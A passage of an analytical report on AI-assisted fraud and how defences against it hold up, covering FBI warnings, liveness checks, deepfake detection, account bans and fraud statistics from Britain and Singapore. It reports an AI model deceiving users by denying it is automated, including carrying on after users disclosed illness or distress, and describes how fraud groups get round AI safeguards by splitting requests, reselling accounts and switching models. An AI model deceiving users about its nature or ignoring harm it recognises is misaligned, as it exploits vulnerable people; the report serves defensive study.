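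| Published | What the scammers did | Advice or action |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Companies falsely offered to recover cryptocurrency | FBI issued a public alert |
| June 2024 | Fake lawyers contacted victims and asked for fees | FBI told victims to research the firm and not to send money |
| April 2025 | Fake IC3 staff claimed to have recovered the money | FBI explained that IC3 never contacts people directly |
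| August 2025 | Fake lawyers refused to appear on camera | FBI told victims to ask for video verification or a law licence |
| September 2025 | Someone copied the IC3 website | FBI told people to type the address themselves |
| February 2026 | Fake law firms used AI-made credentials and a fake IC3 site | OpenAI banned the accounts |
| July 2026 | AI videos of a senior FBI leader advertised a fake IC3 site | FBI repeated that IC3 has no social media presence |

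Scammers were posing as recovery companies, lawyers and federal agents over the same period, although the FBI described these disguises one at a time. The order of the table therefore wrongly suggests that each warning drove the scammers to a new disguise. Victims were losing money to fake law firms from February 2023, before the FBI's alert about recovery companies, and complaints about fake IC3 staff began six months before the FBI's notice about lawyers.

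Some details do match the advice closely enough to suggest that scammers may have adapted to it. The FBI told victims in August 2025 to ask for a photo of a lawyer's licence, and OpenAI found scammers making bar association cards and attorney registration records. The False Witness scammers also promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, which would reassure anyone who had heard about advance fees. They then demanded a 15% "service fee" before the victim could receive the money.

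OpenAI cites the FBI's August notice as a warning about the same scam, which makes a connection more plausible. But OpenAI doesn't give dates for the cards or the promise. A fake law firm would want credentials even without the FBI's advice, and many honest lawyers work for a share of what they recover.

More importantly, scammers may have gone from avoiding video to appearing on it. In August 2025 the FBI treated a refusal to hold video meetings as a warning sign. In July 2026 it warned that scammers were generating video to pose as police officers and other authority figures in live chats. A victim who remembered only the first notice might trust a fake agent because he was willing to appear on camera.

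That is a good reason to withdraw the old advice but doesn't prove that scammers were responding to it. Criminals had faked live video calls before August 2025, and the tools were becoming cheaper for everyone. The two notices also concerned different scams, with people posing as the FBI in July and fake lawyers in August.

The best evidence of learning comes from a less technical scheme in the July notice. A victim who realises what is happening tells the scammers they will report the fraud to IC3. Later, a supposed FBI agent contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger and sends a link to "update" the report. The scammers have prepared for the step most likely to expose them. Because people could always report fraud, we can't measure how long the scammers took to adapt, but this follow-up would make no sense if victims didn't report.

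It is unknown whether OpenAI's bans slowed the False Witness network. The company does not describe what the network's members did afterwards, and nothing connects them to the scammers in the FBI's July notice. The warnings are particularly hard to get to these victims, because someone who has just lost their savings may search online for help and see a scammer's advertisement first. The FBI therefore advises people to avoid sponsored search results.

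### Faked faces and voices

Asking a supposed lawyer to appear on video is an informal liveness check, a test of whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use formal liveness checks when somebody opens an account remotely. These differ from face matching, which compares the applicant with the photo on an identity document. An active check requires the applicant to do something they could not predict, such as turn their head or read out digits. A passive check examines the image for signs of a screen, a printed photo or a mask, for example in the way light reflects from the skin.

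Such checks make a stolen photo much less useful. Some attackers now use face-swapping software that can follow the check's instructions in real time, and send its output to the bank's app in place of the camera's picture. A check that looks only for screens and masks can miss this, so the bank also has to test whether the video came from a real camera. Other attackers pay or trick real people to get them to take the check, and better liveness detection can't stop that because the person taking it is real.

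An attacker may need to pass a check only once. If a company introduces a stricter check for new customers but doesn't recheck existing ones, verified accounts like those GTG-50020's bots stored will keep working. A fall in fake sign-ups would then overstate how much the stricter check had helped.

People who receive a suspicious call or message have to judge it without this equipment. The FBI's notices of May 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 listed the same visual flaws to look for, including distorted hands, inaccurate shadows and unnatural movements. Generators improved a lot over those 14 months, so checking for these flaws is probably much less useful now. The FBI acknowledged in all three notices that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

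The 2025 notices also contain advice that does not depend on how convincing the fake is. Families can agree on a secret word, and anyone can call the person back on a number they already had. These checks are especially useful against recorded voice messages like those in the officials campaign, since a recording can't answer questions. The number must come from an independent source, because a reply through a hijacked account goes to the impersonator.

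Automatic detectors can help, but their results are easy to misread. Suppose a bank carries out 100,000 video checks a month and 100 of them are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine customers will flag 90 fakes and 999 genuine customers. Only about 8% of the people flagged are impostors, so the bank still needs another way to check them.

The 90% catch rate is unlikely to last, because the detector learns from fakes made with existing tools and attackers can change tools. If the rate fell to 50%, the bank would see 1,049 flags a month instead of 1,089, a difference it could easily miss. To track the catch rate, the bank would have to test the detector regularly on recent fakes that criminals had used, including the blurred and compressed copies that circulate on messaging apps, because a high score on clean laboratory examples is weak evidence that it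 can catch those.

Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork because the generator marks its output, either with a visible logo or with a hidden signal that software can read. But scammers can crop or blur a logo, editing may damage a hidden signal, and some generators add neither. The FBI advises people to look for watermarks, among other things, in a suspicious video. A generator's watermark is good evidence that AI made the video, but a video without one may still be fake.

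## Identifying how fraud operations get round AI developers' safeguards

Detectors and watermarks only help once somebody has made a fake. AI developers can act earlier by refusing requests, running classifiers and banning accounts, but fraud operations have five main ways round these safeguards. They make requests that look harmless on their own, split their work across several providers, replace banned accounts with new or resold ones, use models that have no safeguards, and pay people to do what AI cannot.

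### The dating-app studio

GTG-15001, the studio with more than 20 dating apps, used all of these except models without safeguards. About three in four profiles on the apps were AI personas and the rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid, but it advertised the apps to people in the United States as fully human. Users had a quota of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio could make money just by keeping them talking, without ever bringing up an investment.

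Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas behind the 2.36 million messages that Claude handled in two weeks of April 2026. At least 25,000 people talked to these personas, so the average was at most about 94 messages per person. Anthropic describes the case as similar to the Telegram romance bot it found in 2025, but much larger.

The paid workers did the tasks Claude could not, mainly making live video calls and following users back on social media. They joined by invitation and earned a fee for each message, call or follow. A video call with one real person presumably made the other profiles more believable. For their messages, a small model from another provider suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. An image-editing model made the profile pictures.

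Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers in scam compounds routinely used face-swapping software for brief "verification" calls, so scammers may soon not need to show a real face on live video.

The studio instructed Claude never to admit to being automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. An honest companion or role-play app could use much the same instructions, but its users would know they were talking to an AI. No single exchange showed the false advertising or the payments, so a classifier reading the conversations had very little evidence of fraud to detect.

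Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but carried on. Better training might fix that failure. Detecting the harm in the other exchanges requires information from outside the chat, such as the app's advertisements.

The studio bought access through Chinese resellers and rotated between accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts, including many throwaway organisations and accounts that employees held directly. It also passed details to other AI labs, Apple and Google. Most of the accounts belonged to reseller networks that Anthropic often disrupts through its general enforcement against account abuse. The studio was probably easier to detect through its accounts than through what its personas wrote.

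### Requests that look harmless

Many fraud requests are too ordinary to refuse. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported a network that mostly asked for translations of short comments between Urdu and English, for a scam in which people pay to release their earnings from a fake job. That June, OpenAI (2025) described another network, which offered high salaries for liking social media posts. It wrote to people in languages including Swahili and Haitian Creole, and most of its requests were also for translation. The operators of an investment scam, very likely in Nigeria, directed ChatGPT to a social media platform's public terms of service and asked it to check draft advertisements against them, as honest advertisers also do. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange alone.

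An operation can split a request that looks harmful into smaller ones. The best evidence comes from a case of malware development rather than fraud. GTG-30006, an Iranian group that built surveillance malware, used free accounts under 16 separate organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of its openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the group spread the work over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller requests, so we don't know how large the difference was.

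A romance scammer doesn't need to split up requests to hide their purpose, because most of the messages are friendly to begin with. For the same reason, the methods researchers use to break classifiers in the laboratory matter less for this kind of fraud than for malware.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether content filters could recognise a romance scam from its text. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 conversations, each a week long, that covered first contact and trust-building but not the demand for money. Romance scam experts reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The team ran every message through three filters that companies offer to app developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. The table shows the share of conversations in which each filter flagged at least one message.

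| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance scam | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers put the three filters' true detection rate for romance scams at 0.0%. OpenAI's filter flagged almost a fifth of the scams, but when the researchers read the messages flagged by any of the three filters, they found that every flag was a mistake. One filter, for example, had classed some affectionate teasing as harassment.

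That result is less damning than it sounds. OpenAI's filter and Perspective look mainly for abusive and toxic language, and they missed every tax scam too. Llama Guard's result is more informative because it caught nearly all the tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but none of the romance scams. A filter strict enough to catch romance scams from the text alone would probably also flag a lot of real couples. The test also left out the developers' own investigations, which can consider how many people a user is writing to.

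Unlike lies about money, lies about being an AI do happen within a single exchange. Gressel and colleagues gave three models a persona and told them to pass as human, then asked each one in five different ways whether it was an AI. In 300 attempts, none of the models admitted it. GTG-15001's instructions worked in much the same way a year later. Developers could train models to tell the truth when a user sincerely asks, although someone who has chosen a role-play app may want the character to deny being an AI.

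### Several providers, and models without safeguards

GTG-15001 divided its work, so each AI provider could see only part of the operation. The company whose model suggested replies to the human workers could not see Claude's conversations, and Anthropic could not see those workers' chats.

The studio may have used several providers for practical reasons rather than to hide. A small model is cheaper, and a conversational model may not be able to edit pictures. Using several providers is therefore weak evidence of evasion, even though it makes detection harder. A group of Chinese-language phishers asked ChatGPT to research further automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, which is also weak evidence of evasion. OpenAI could not confirm that they went on to use DeepSeek this way.

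Evidence of evasion is much stronger when somebody changes models after a refusal and gives the reason. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking capabilities, then gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to an older Claude model and to another American company's model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

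In a second example, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help, according to OpenAI.

Neither case is fraud, and there is much less evidence of scammers changing models after a refusal. One likely reason is that they seldom need to, because most of the help they want is with ordinary tasks, such as translating love letters, that a model is unlikely to refuse.

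Criminals can also buy "dark AI", which sellers advertise as free of restrictions. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 on cybercrime forums, and later extended the data to July 2026. Forum users often asked for free access to these tools but said very little about how well they worked. Most of the AI they adopted was mainstream. Hughes and colleagues see encouraging signs that developers' safeguards are limiting new harms.

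Some dark AI is mainstream AI under another name. Hughes and colleagues cite 2023 research by Lin and colleagues, which found that 212 services selling ways round models' restrictions relied on eight underlying services. A provider that cut off one of the eight could have disrupted many sellers at once.

An open-weight model on an operation's own computers is a more serious problem for developers, because it leaves nothing in their logs. The shortage of documented fraud cases is therefore poor evidence that such use is rare. A ban also does little once a system runs on local models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system of this kind. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's part in the development, but the finished system kept working. A scam company could likewise write its software with a leading model and then run its conversations on a local model that the model's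 developer can't switch off.

### Resold accounts and what bans achieve

AI companies forbid customers to resell access and block some countries, which has created a market for "shadow" services. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), these services sell access to leading models at a discount and without regional limits. Many of their customers may be honest, since researchers and students in blocked countries have few other ways to use these models. The fact that an account belongs to a reseller is therefore not good evidence that the people using it are committing fraud.

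The resellers themselves often depend on fraud. Anthropic says they open thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen cards. It says they also use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. In one hacking case, a criminal used a company's stolen key for about three weeks.

Resale also mixes evidence about different customers in one account. One account Anthropic investigated looked like a single user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A classifier that looks for a pattern across such an account may find a biologist's grant application alongside another customer's love letters. But resellers share equipment, which can expose them. Anthropic traced this account's logins to proxies also used by an account farm it had already banned.

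Two cases from 2026 show how quickly a determined user can return after a ban. In May, Anthropic banned the platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude. The platform was back within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partner services that store no data. In the other case, the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

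Alibaba has far more money than a typical scam company, so its speed is not a fair estimate of how fast scammers recover. But a scam company can rent accounts from the same kind of reseller, as GTG-15001 did.

Bans still cost an operation something, and the cost depends heavily on how fast they come:

*added cost per message = price of a replacement account ÷ messages sent before the ban*

At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Suppose a romance scam uses its accounts just as heavily and pays $10 to replace each one. If an account lasts a week, it sends about 6,000 messages, so a ban adds less than a fifth of a cent to the cost of each message. That adds about 16 cents for someone who receives 94 messages, the average for GTG-15001's users. If the developer bans each account after an hour, the added cost rises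 to about $26 per person. That could make an app that sells coins unprofitable, but it would be a minor expense for a scammer who expects to take $50,000 from a single victim.

Delay matters more when an operation depends on one provider. If Claude stopped answering, thousands of GTG-15001's personas would stop replying at once. The paid workers could keep only some of the conversations going, and some users would probably lose interest before the studio found another model.

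A ban can change a group's methods without stopping it. OpenAI banned a Russian influence operation called Stop News in 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again in 2025. By then the group was making far fewer images with ChatGPT, and a French government agency found that the group's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it. But the group had also begun to post videos made with other companies' AI tools.

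The information that investigators collect before a ban may be more useful than the ban. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the fake-job scam in Urdu, and one from WhatsApp led it to the Poipet network. Sharing information also helps when a banned group moves to a competitor. In 2025, Anthropic published a report on an influence operation, which allowed OpenAI to link the operation to a group it had banned the year before. Without that report, each company might have thought it was dealing with a different group.

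Banning an operation also ends the developer's view of it, at least until it returns. If the developer bans some of a scam network's accounts before identifying the rest, the scammers can keep using the others, now warned that they have been detected. But victims may lose more money each week the developer keeps watching, so the case for waiting is much weaker in fraud than in espionage.

### How much AI adds

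In October 2025, OpenAI reported that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new attack capabilities. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them.

That ratio is encouraging but doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. It compares numbers of uses, and one translated script can go to thousands of people, while one question about a suspicious text usually protects one person. OpenAI can also count only the scam use it recognises, and much scam use looks like ordinary translation, so the true ratio may well be lower. Still, people check possible scams with ChatGPT millions of times a month, so tighter restrictions on discussing scams could do real harm.

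Research on criminal forums mostly supports the sceptics. Hughes and colleagues found that AI had caused little disruption overall, and that its main effects were in search-engine spam, social media bots and some romance scams. Low-skilled offenders gained little from AI coding tools because they could already download ready-made scripts. But the study deliberately excluded serious organised crime, including the scam compounds, so it covers only part of the fraud that matters here.

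*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) studied nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, with 67,976 posts from February 2018 to January 2026. Members often discussed AI where they taught one another hacking, card fraud and other techniques, but rarely where they discussed exploiting banks or laundering money. This fits insiders' accounts of compounds, where senior people handle the payments. The posts are weaker evidence of actual use, because fraudsters with a working method may see no reason to post about it.

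Official figures for AI-enabled fraud are also low. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. The Consumer Federation of America estimates losses of $6.3 billion, about seven times as much. It applied roughly the same multiple to online crime as a whole, so its estimate is probably the FBI's figure scaled up and not independent evidence. Both figures also miss victims who didn't realise AI was involved.

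GTG-15001 is the best example of AI adding substantially to a fraud operation. Claude handled about 169,000 messages a day, which would take about 170 people at the rate assumed earlier for a scam compound (1,000 messages per worker per day). The division that Gressel and colleagues mapped in Myanmar had about 260 people chatting with targets. Claude therefore did the conversational work of a fair-sized scam company, and the operation didn't need dormitories or guards to get that work done.

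The number of people GTG-15001 reached is less remarkable. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, the trafficked worker with the AI-based software, targeted about twice as many in a month, but GTG-15001 kept up much longer conversations. Anthropic does not report how much the users spent, so we cannot tell whether these conversations earned more than human workers would have.

AI might also be better at the job than people. Gressel and colleagues tested this on 22 volunteers, who thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its software delayed replies, added typing errors and restarted the conversation after long silences. Both partners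 followed a plan based on scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for trust (p = 0.007), and one called it "a very good listener". They sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

With so few volunteers, the difference in installations could be partly luck. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the four people who installed the human's app all installed the AI's as well, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The AI also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some people may have preferred the productivity app.

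The human partners were probably less persuasive than real scammers, who have months of practice. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying after one message. Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The experiment makes it plausible that AI can match a moderately skilled person at building trust, but the 46% and 18% figures do not indicate how many people would lose money.

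When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but hindsight alone would not tell people which partner to choose. The volunteers must have noticed differences between the partners and explained them away. A dating-app user who has been warned that some profiles are automated might therefore spot them more often than these volunteers did before they were told.

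OpenAI's description of old methods with AI attached fits GTG-15001 fairly well, since fake dating profiles are much older than chatbots. But running thousands of them now takes less labour, and that can do a great deal of harm even if the methods are old. The sceptics have a stronger case about the parts of a scam other than conversation. OpenAI thinks that how a scam reaches people contributes significantly to its success, however much AI it uses. The "Date Bait" romance scam in Indonesia relied on targeted advertisements, and GTG-15001 relied on app stores. The studio could replace Claude with another model, but if Apple and Google removed its apps, it would reach far fewer people.

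## Measuring how long a defence holds and whether fraud fell or moved

If Apple and Google remove a fraudulent dating app, its operator might put a new one in the stores a month later or find users through advertisements instead. To judge what the removal achieved, an investigator has to measure how long the loss of users lasted and how much of the fraud moved elsewhere.

### How quickly a defence wears off

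In the table below, F₀ is the weekly number of fraud cases before a defence, F₁ is the lower number just after it, and F(t) is the number t weeks later.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Adaptation lag, first workaround | Date of the first working workaround − date the defence started |
| Adaptation lag, wide use | Date when a chosen share of operations (say half) use a workaround − date the defence started |
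| Share of lost volume recovered | (F(t) − F₁) ÷ (F₀ − F₁) |
| Half-life of the defence | Time until the share recovered reaches 50% |

Suppose a new payment check cuts one type of fraud from 1,000 cases a week to 300, and eight weeks later there are 650 a week. Scammers have recovered 350 of the 700 weekly cases they had lost, or half, so the check's half-life is eight weeks.

A short lag doesn't always mean a short half-life. The makers of the Tycoon kit had new hosting within two days of the takedown, but three months later the kit's traffic was still far below its old level. Investigators also tend to overestimate the lag, because they usually date a workaround from when they noticed it.

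Ideally, F₀ is the amount of fraud there would have been without the defence, which may differ from the amount before it. If fraud started at 1,000 cases a week and was already growing by 1% a week, it would have reached about 1,350 cases a week after 30 weeks without the defence. A count of 1,000 in that week would look like complete failure, although the defence was still preventing about 350 cases. Data from similar banks or countries without the defence can help estimate what the growth would have been.

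It isn't always necessary to wait for half the reduction to disappear:

*half-life = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(reduction at the start ÷ reduction after t weeks)*

If a reduction of 700 cases has shrunk to 495 after four weeks, the estimate is again eight weeks. This shortcut assumes that the defence loses the same proportion of its remaining effect every week, which is a poor assumption when the fraud operations all rent the same kit and one update can restore them all.

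### Defences that have not failed yet

A list of defeated defences leaves out the ones that worked best, such as chip cards. Criminals used to copy the magnetic stripe of a bank card onto a fake one, but chip cards made the copies useless in most shops. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which compiles figures from British banks, this type of fraud has been in decline since 2008. Losses were £36.9 million in 2016 and £4.7 million in 2025, the same as in 2021. Chip cards have no measurable half-life as a defence against copying, because scammers have not recovered half of what they lost.

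Statisticians call such an observation censored. The half-life is unknown, but it is longer than the time observed so far. Dropping the censored cases and averaging the rest will underestimate how long defences last.

Suppose a bank has introduced eight defences. Four lost half their effect after 4, 8, 12 and 20 weeks. The other four still have more than half their effect after 6, 16, 30 and 40 weeks. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, includes each of those four in the calculation for as long as the bank has observed it.

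| Week of a failure | Defences under observation just before | Share that survived this failure | Estimated share still holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 7/8 | 88% |
| 8 | 6 | 5/6 | 73% |
| 12 | 5 | 4/5 | 58% |
| 20 | 3 | 2/3 | 39% |

Each figure in the last column is the figure above it multiplied by the share that survived the latest failure. The estimate drops below 50% at week 20, so the typical half-life is about 20 weeks. Averaging only the four failures gives 11 weeks, which is too short. Counting the other four as if they had failed today raises the average to 17 weeks, which is still too short.

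The estimate of 20 weeks is very rough because it is based on only eight defences. The method also assumes that new defences will last about as long as old ones did. If scammers are getting faster at adapting, it will overestimate how long new defences last.

### What a temporary defence prevents in a year

The payment check in the first example prevents 700 cases in its first week. Someone who measured it only then might multiply by 52 and report 36,400 prevented cases a year. But if half of the remaining reduction disappears every eight weeks, the check prevents 700 × 2^(−t/8) cases a week after t weeks, and the year's total is the area under that curve:

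*∫₀⁵² 700 × 2^(−t/8) dt = 700 × (8 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−52/8)) ≈ 7,990*

The first estimate was more than four times too high. Since 8 ÷ ln 2 is about 11.5, the check provides at most the benefit of 11.5 weeks at full strength, however long the bank runs it. Nearly all of that benefit comes in the first year.

A control with a longer half-life can stop more fraud over a year than one with a larger initial effect. If the check had stopped 900 cases a week at first instead of 700, the year's total would have been about 10,270. If it had started at 700 but had a half-life of 16 weeks, the total would have been about 14,460. A bank that chooses between two controls after a month's trial could therefore easily pick the one that stops fewer cases over the year.

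### Displacement and its opposite

Even fraud that a defence has stopped may reappear elsewhere, which is known as displacement. Scammers can switch countries, for example from targeting Singaporeans to targeting Australians, or switch channels, from phone calls to social media. They can also change method, from posing as a bank to selling fake investments, or look for different victims, such as older people.

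The opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, happens when a defence protects people it was not meant to cover. In a trial described in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026), police gave banks the details of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. This could protect people the original scam had never reached.

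Criminologists have studied both effects for decades. Guerette and Bowers (2009) analysed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder to commit. They found 102 evaluations that allowed a total of 574 checks for displacement or diffusion, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. The Center reports that when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the gains. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) likewise found that displacement was far from inevitable and that diffusion was more likely.

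These are good reasons not to assume that fraud always moves, but 26% is not a sensible estimate for online scams. The reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and many of the 574 checks came from the same evaluations. More importantly, a burglar who moves to another town has to travel there and learn the streets, while a scam company can target victims in another country with a new list of phone numbers and a translation tool, though it may also need local bank accounts.

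The net effect of a defence is:

*net effect = fraud prevented directly − fraud displaced + fraud prevented by diffusion*

Suppose that 40% of the 7,990 cases prevented by the payment check reappear elsewhere, and that diffusion prevents another 10%. The net effect is 7,990 − 3,196 + 799, or 5,593 fewer cases. (This assumes that displaced scammers return as the check wears off. If they stay in their new line of business as well, the net effect is smaller.)

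The same calculation can give the opposite result when it counts money instead of victims. If an ordinary case costs the victim $500 and a displaced one costs $2,000, the check prevents about $4.4 million in losses, but displaced fraud adds $6.4 million. Total losses rise by about $2 million even though there are 5,593 fewer victims.

### Britain's refund rule

When scammers trick customers into sending them money, British banks report it as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims who pay by ordinary domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half of the refund, so a bank that holds scammers' accounts now has a financial reason to close them.

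Two reports published within three weeks of each other seem to conflict on whether losses fell after the rule. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses after the rule were 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. UK Finance found that losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the two reports date a scam. Frontier counts it when the customer pays, and UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. If someone paid into a fake fund in early 2024 and complained a year later, Frontier would count the loss in 2024 and UK Finance would count it in 2025. Victims of investment scams may take up to 18 months on average to report them, according to figures that Frontier cites from Refundee, a firm that represents victims.

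Frontier collected its data in December 2025, when many recent victims had not yet come forward. To make the periods before and after the rule comparable, it counted only scams that victims reported within six months. This is a sensible way to handle incomplete data, but it means Frontier could not evaluate investment scams, which account for £221.5 million of UK Finance's total. UK Finance (2026) rightly raises this objection. When Frontier arranged its data by claim date and excluded investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed.

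Neither organisation is neutral. The Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule, commissioned Frontier's evaluation. UK Finance represents the banks that pay the refunds, and wants technology and telephone companies to share the cost.

Frontier also had to allow for losses peaking every summer. Its earlier period ran from April to December 2023, so summer (June to September) made up four of its nine months, compared with four of twelve in the later period. Suppose losses are always £40 million in a summer month and £30 million in any other. The monthly average would then fall from £34.4 million to £33.3 million even though nothing had changed. Frontier removed this effect with a regression that estimates the summer months separately.

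It is harder to show that the rule caused the fall, because the rule applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Frontier's best evidence is that the banks with the most to lose improved the most. The five that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. But an unusually high rate often falls by itself, so some of this difference would probably have appeared without the rule. The banks also told Frontier that the rule had prompted or accelerated many of their new controls, so the rule probably contributed, but it is uncertain how much of the £73 million it explains.

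Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts were stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase was displacement, the net reduction was £34 million instead of £73 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023. Most of these payments are already in Frontier's main figure, so subtracting them would count them twice.

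Displacement could also mean that the rule cost more than it saved. Frontier compares the £73 million reduction with £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for banks and finds a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the net reduction were only £34 million, the costs would exceed it by £10 million to £22 million. That is a pessimistic case, because some of the increase in international fraud would probably have happened anyway, and domestic fraud might have grown without the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator acknowledges in *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* that criminals are adapting.

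The consumer group Which? (2026) points to transfers between accounts at the same bank as another gap. UK Finance's count of these scam payments rose by 269% in 2025, but the money lost rose only from £6.7 million to £9.2 million. Scammers may well be exploiting the gap, but these transfers are still a small part of the problem.

### Scams that a name check can and cannot stop

British banks also use confirmation of payee, the name check that the FATF recommends. It should work best against what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, in which a scammer diverts money that the customer meant to pay to a real supplier or move to safety on the bank's advice. It should do much less against malicious payees, such as the seller of a fake investment, because the customer is paying the account they intended to pay. The table totals UK Finance's figures for both kinds of scam.

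| Losses | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious redirection | £284 million | £198 million | £139 million |
| Malicious payee | £299 million | £262 million | £437 million |
| Total | £583 million | £460 million | £576 million |

The 2023 figures make almost complete displacement from redirection scams to payee scams much less likely than a comparison of 2021 with 2025 alone suggests. Between 2021 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £145 million and payee losses rose by £138 million. But £86 million of the fall in redirection losses came by 2023, and payee losses also fell over that period. Payee losses then rose by £176 million in two years, about three times the further fall in redirection losses. Even if every pound that left redirection scams after 2023 went into payee scams, most of the increase must have another cause.

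Redirection scams, in which scammers pose as the police or a bank, show one of the most durable falls in the British figures. Cases fell every year, from 29,406 in 2021 to 6,016 in 2025. UK Finance credits public campaigns and warnings during payment. That is plausible, because the advice that a bank will never ask a customer to move money to a "safe account" holds whatever story the scammers tell. The name check probably helped too, but UK Finance does not measure its effect, and Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists it as out of scope.

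One-time passcodes for online card payments have held up less well. Scammers now persuade customers to read the codes out, and cases of fraud with stolen card details reached a record 3.2 million in 2025. But the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance attributes partly to the codes. A defence that scammers can get round may still limit how much they take each time.

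Revisions to the figures can also look like changes in fraud. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported that APP cases fell by 20% in 2024, but UK Finance's restated figures, published a year later, show a fall of 0.4%. Refund rates are also easy to misread. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) puts the share of losses refunded since the rule began at 88%, compared with UK Finance's 61% for 2024, but the 88% excludes losses that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier's like-for-like measure shows a smaller rise, from 54% to 65%.

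### Singapore

The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* reports that cases fell by 27.6% in 2025, to 37,308, and losses fell by 17.9%, to S$913.1 million. In the first half of 2026, cases were 14.4% lower and losses 17.9% lower than in the first half of 2025.

The fall in losses in 2025 is weaker evidence than the fall in cases. Four cases made up S$237.9 million of the 2024 total, according to Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Losses fell by less than that the following year, by S$199.3 million. Without those four cases, losses would have risen by about 4%, although a fair comparison would also leave out the largest cases of 2025. The median loss, which a few huge cases cannot distort, rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644, according to Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost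 a Quarter in 2025* (2026). In early 2026, by contrast, the median fell by a fifth and cases of S$100,000 or more fell by a quarter, so that improvement looks much more solid.

One large loss can also hide a fall in other losses. Losses to scammers who impersonated friends and relatives on social media rose 71% in the first half of 2026, to S$3.9 million, but they would have fallen without one victim's loss of S$2.1 million.

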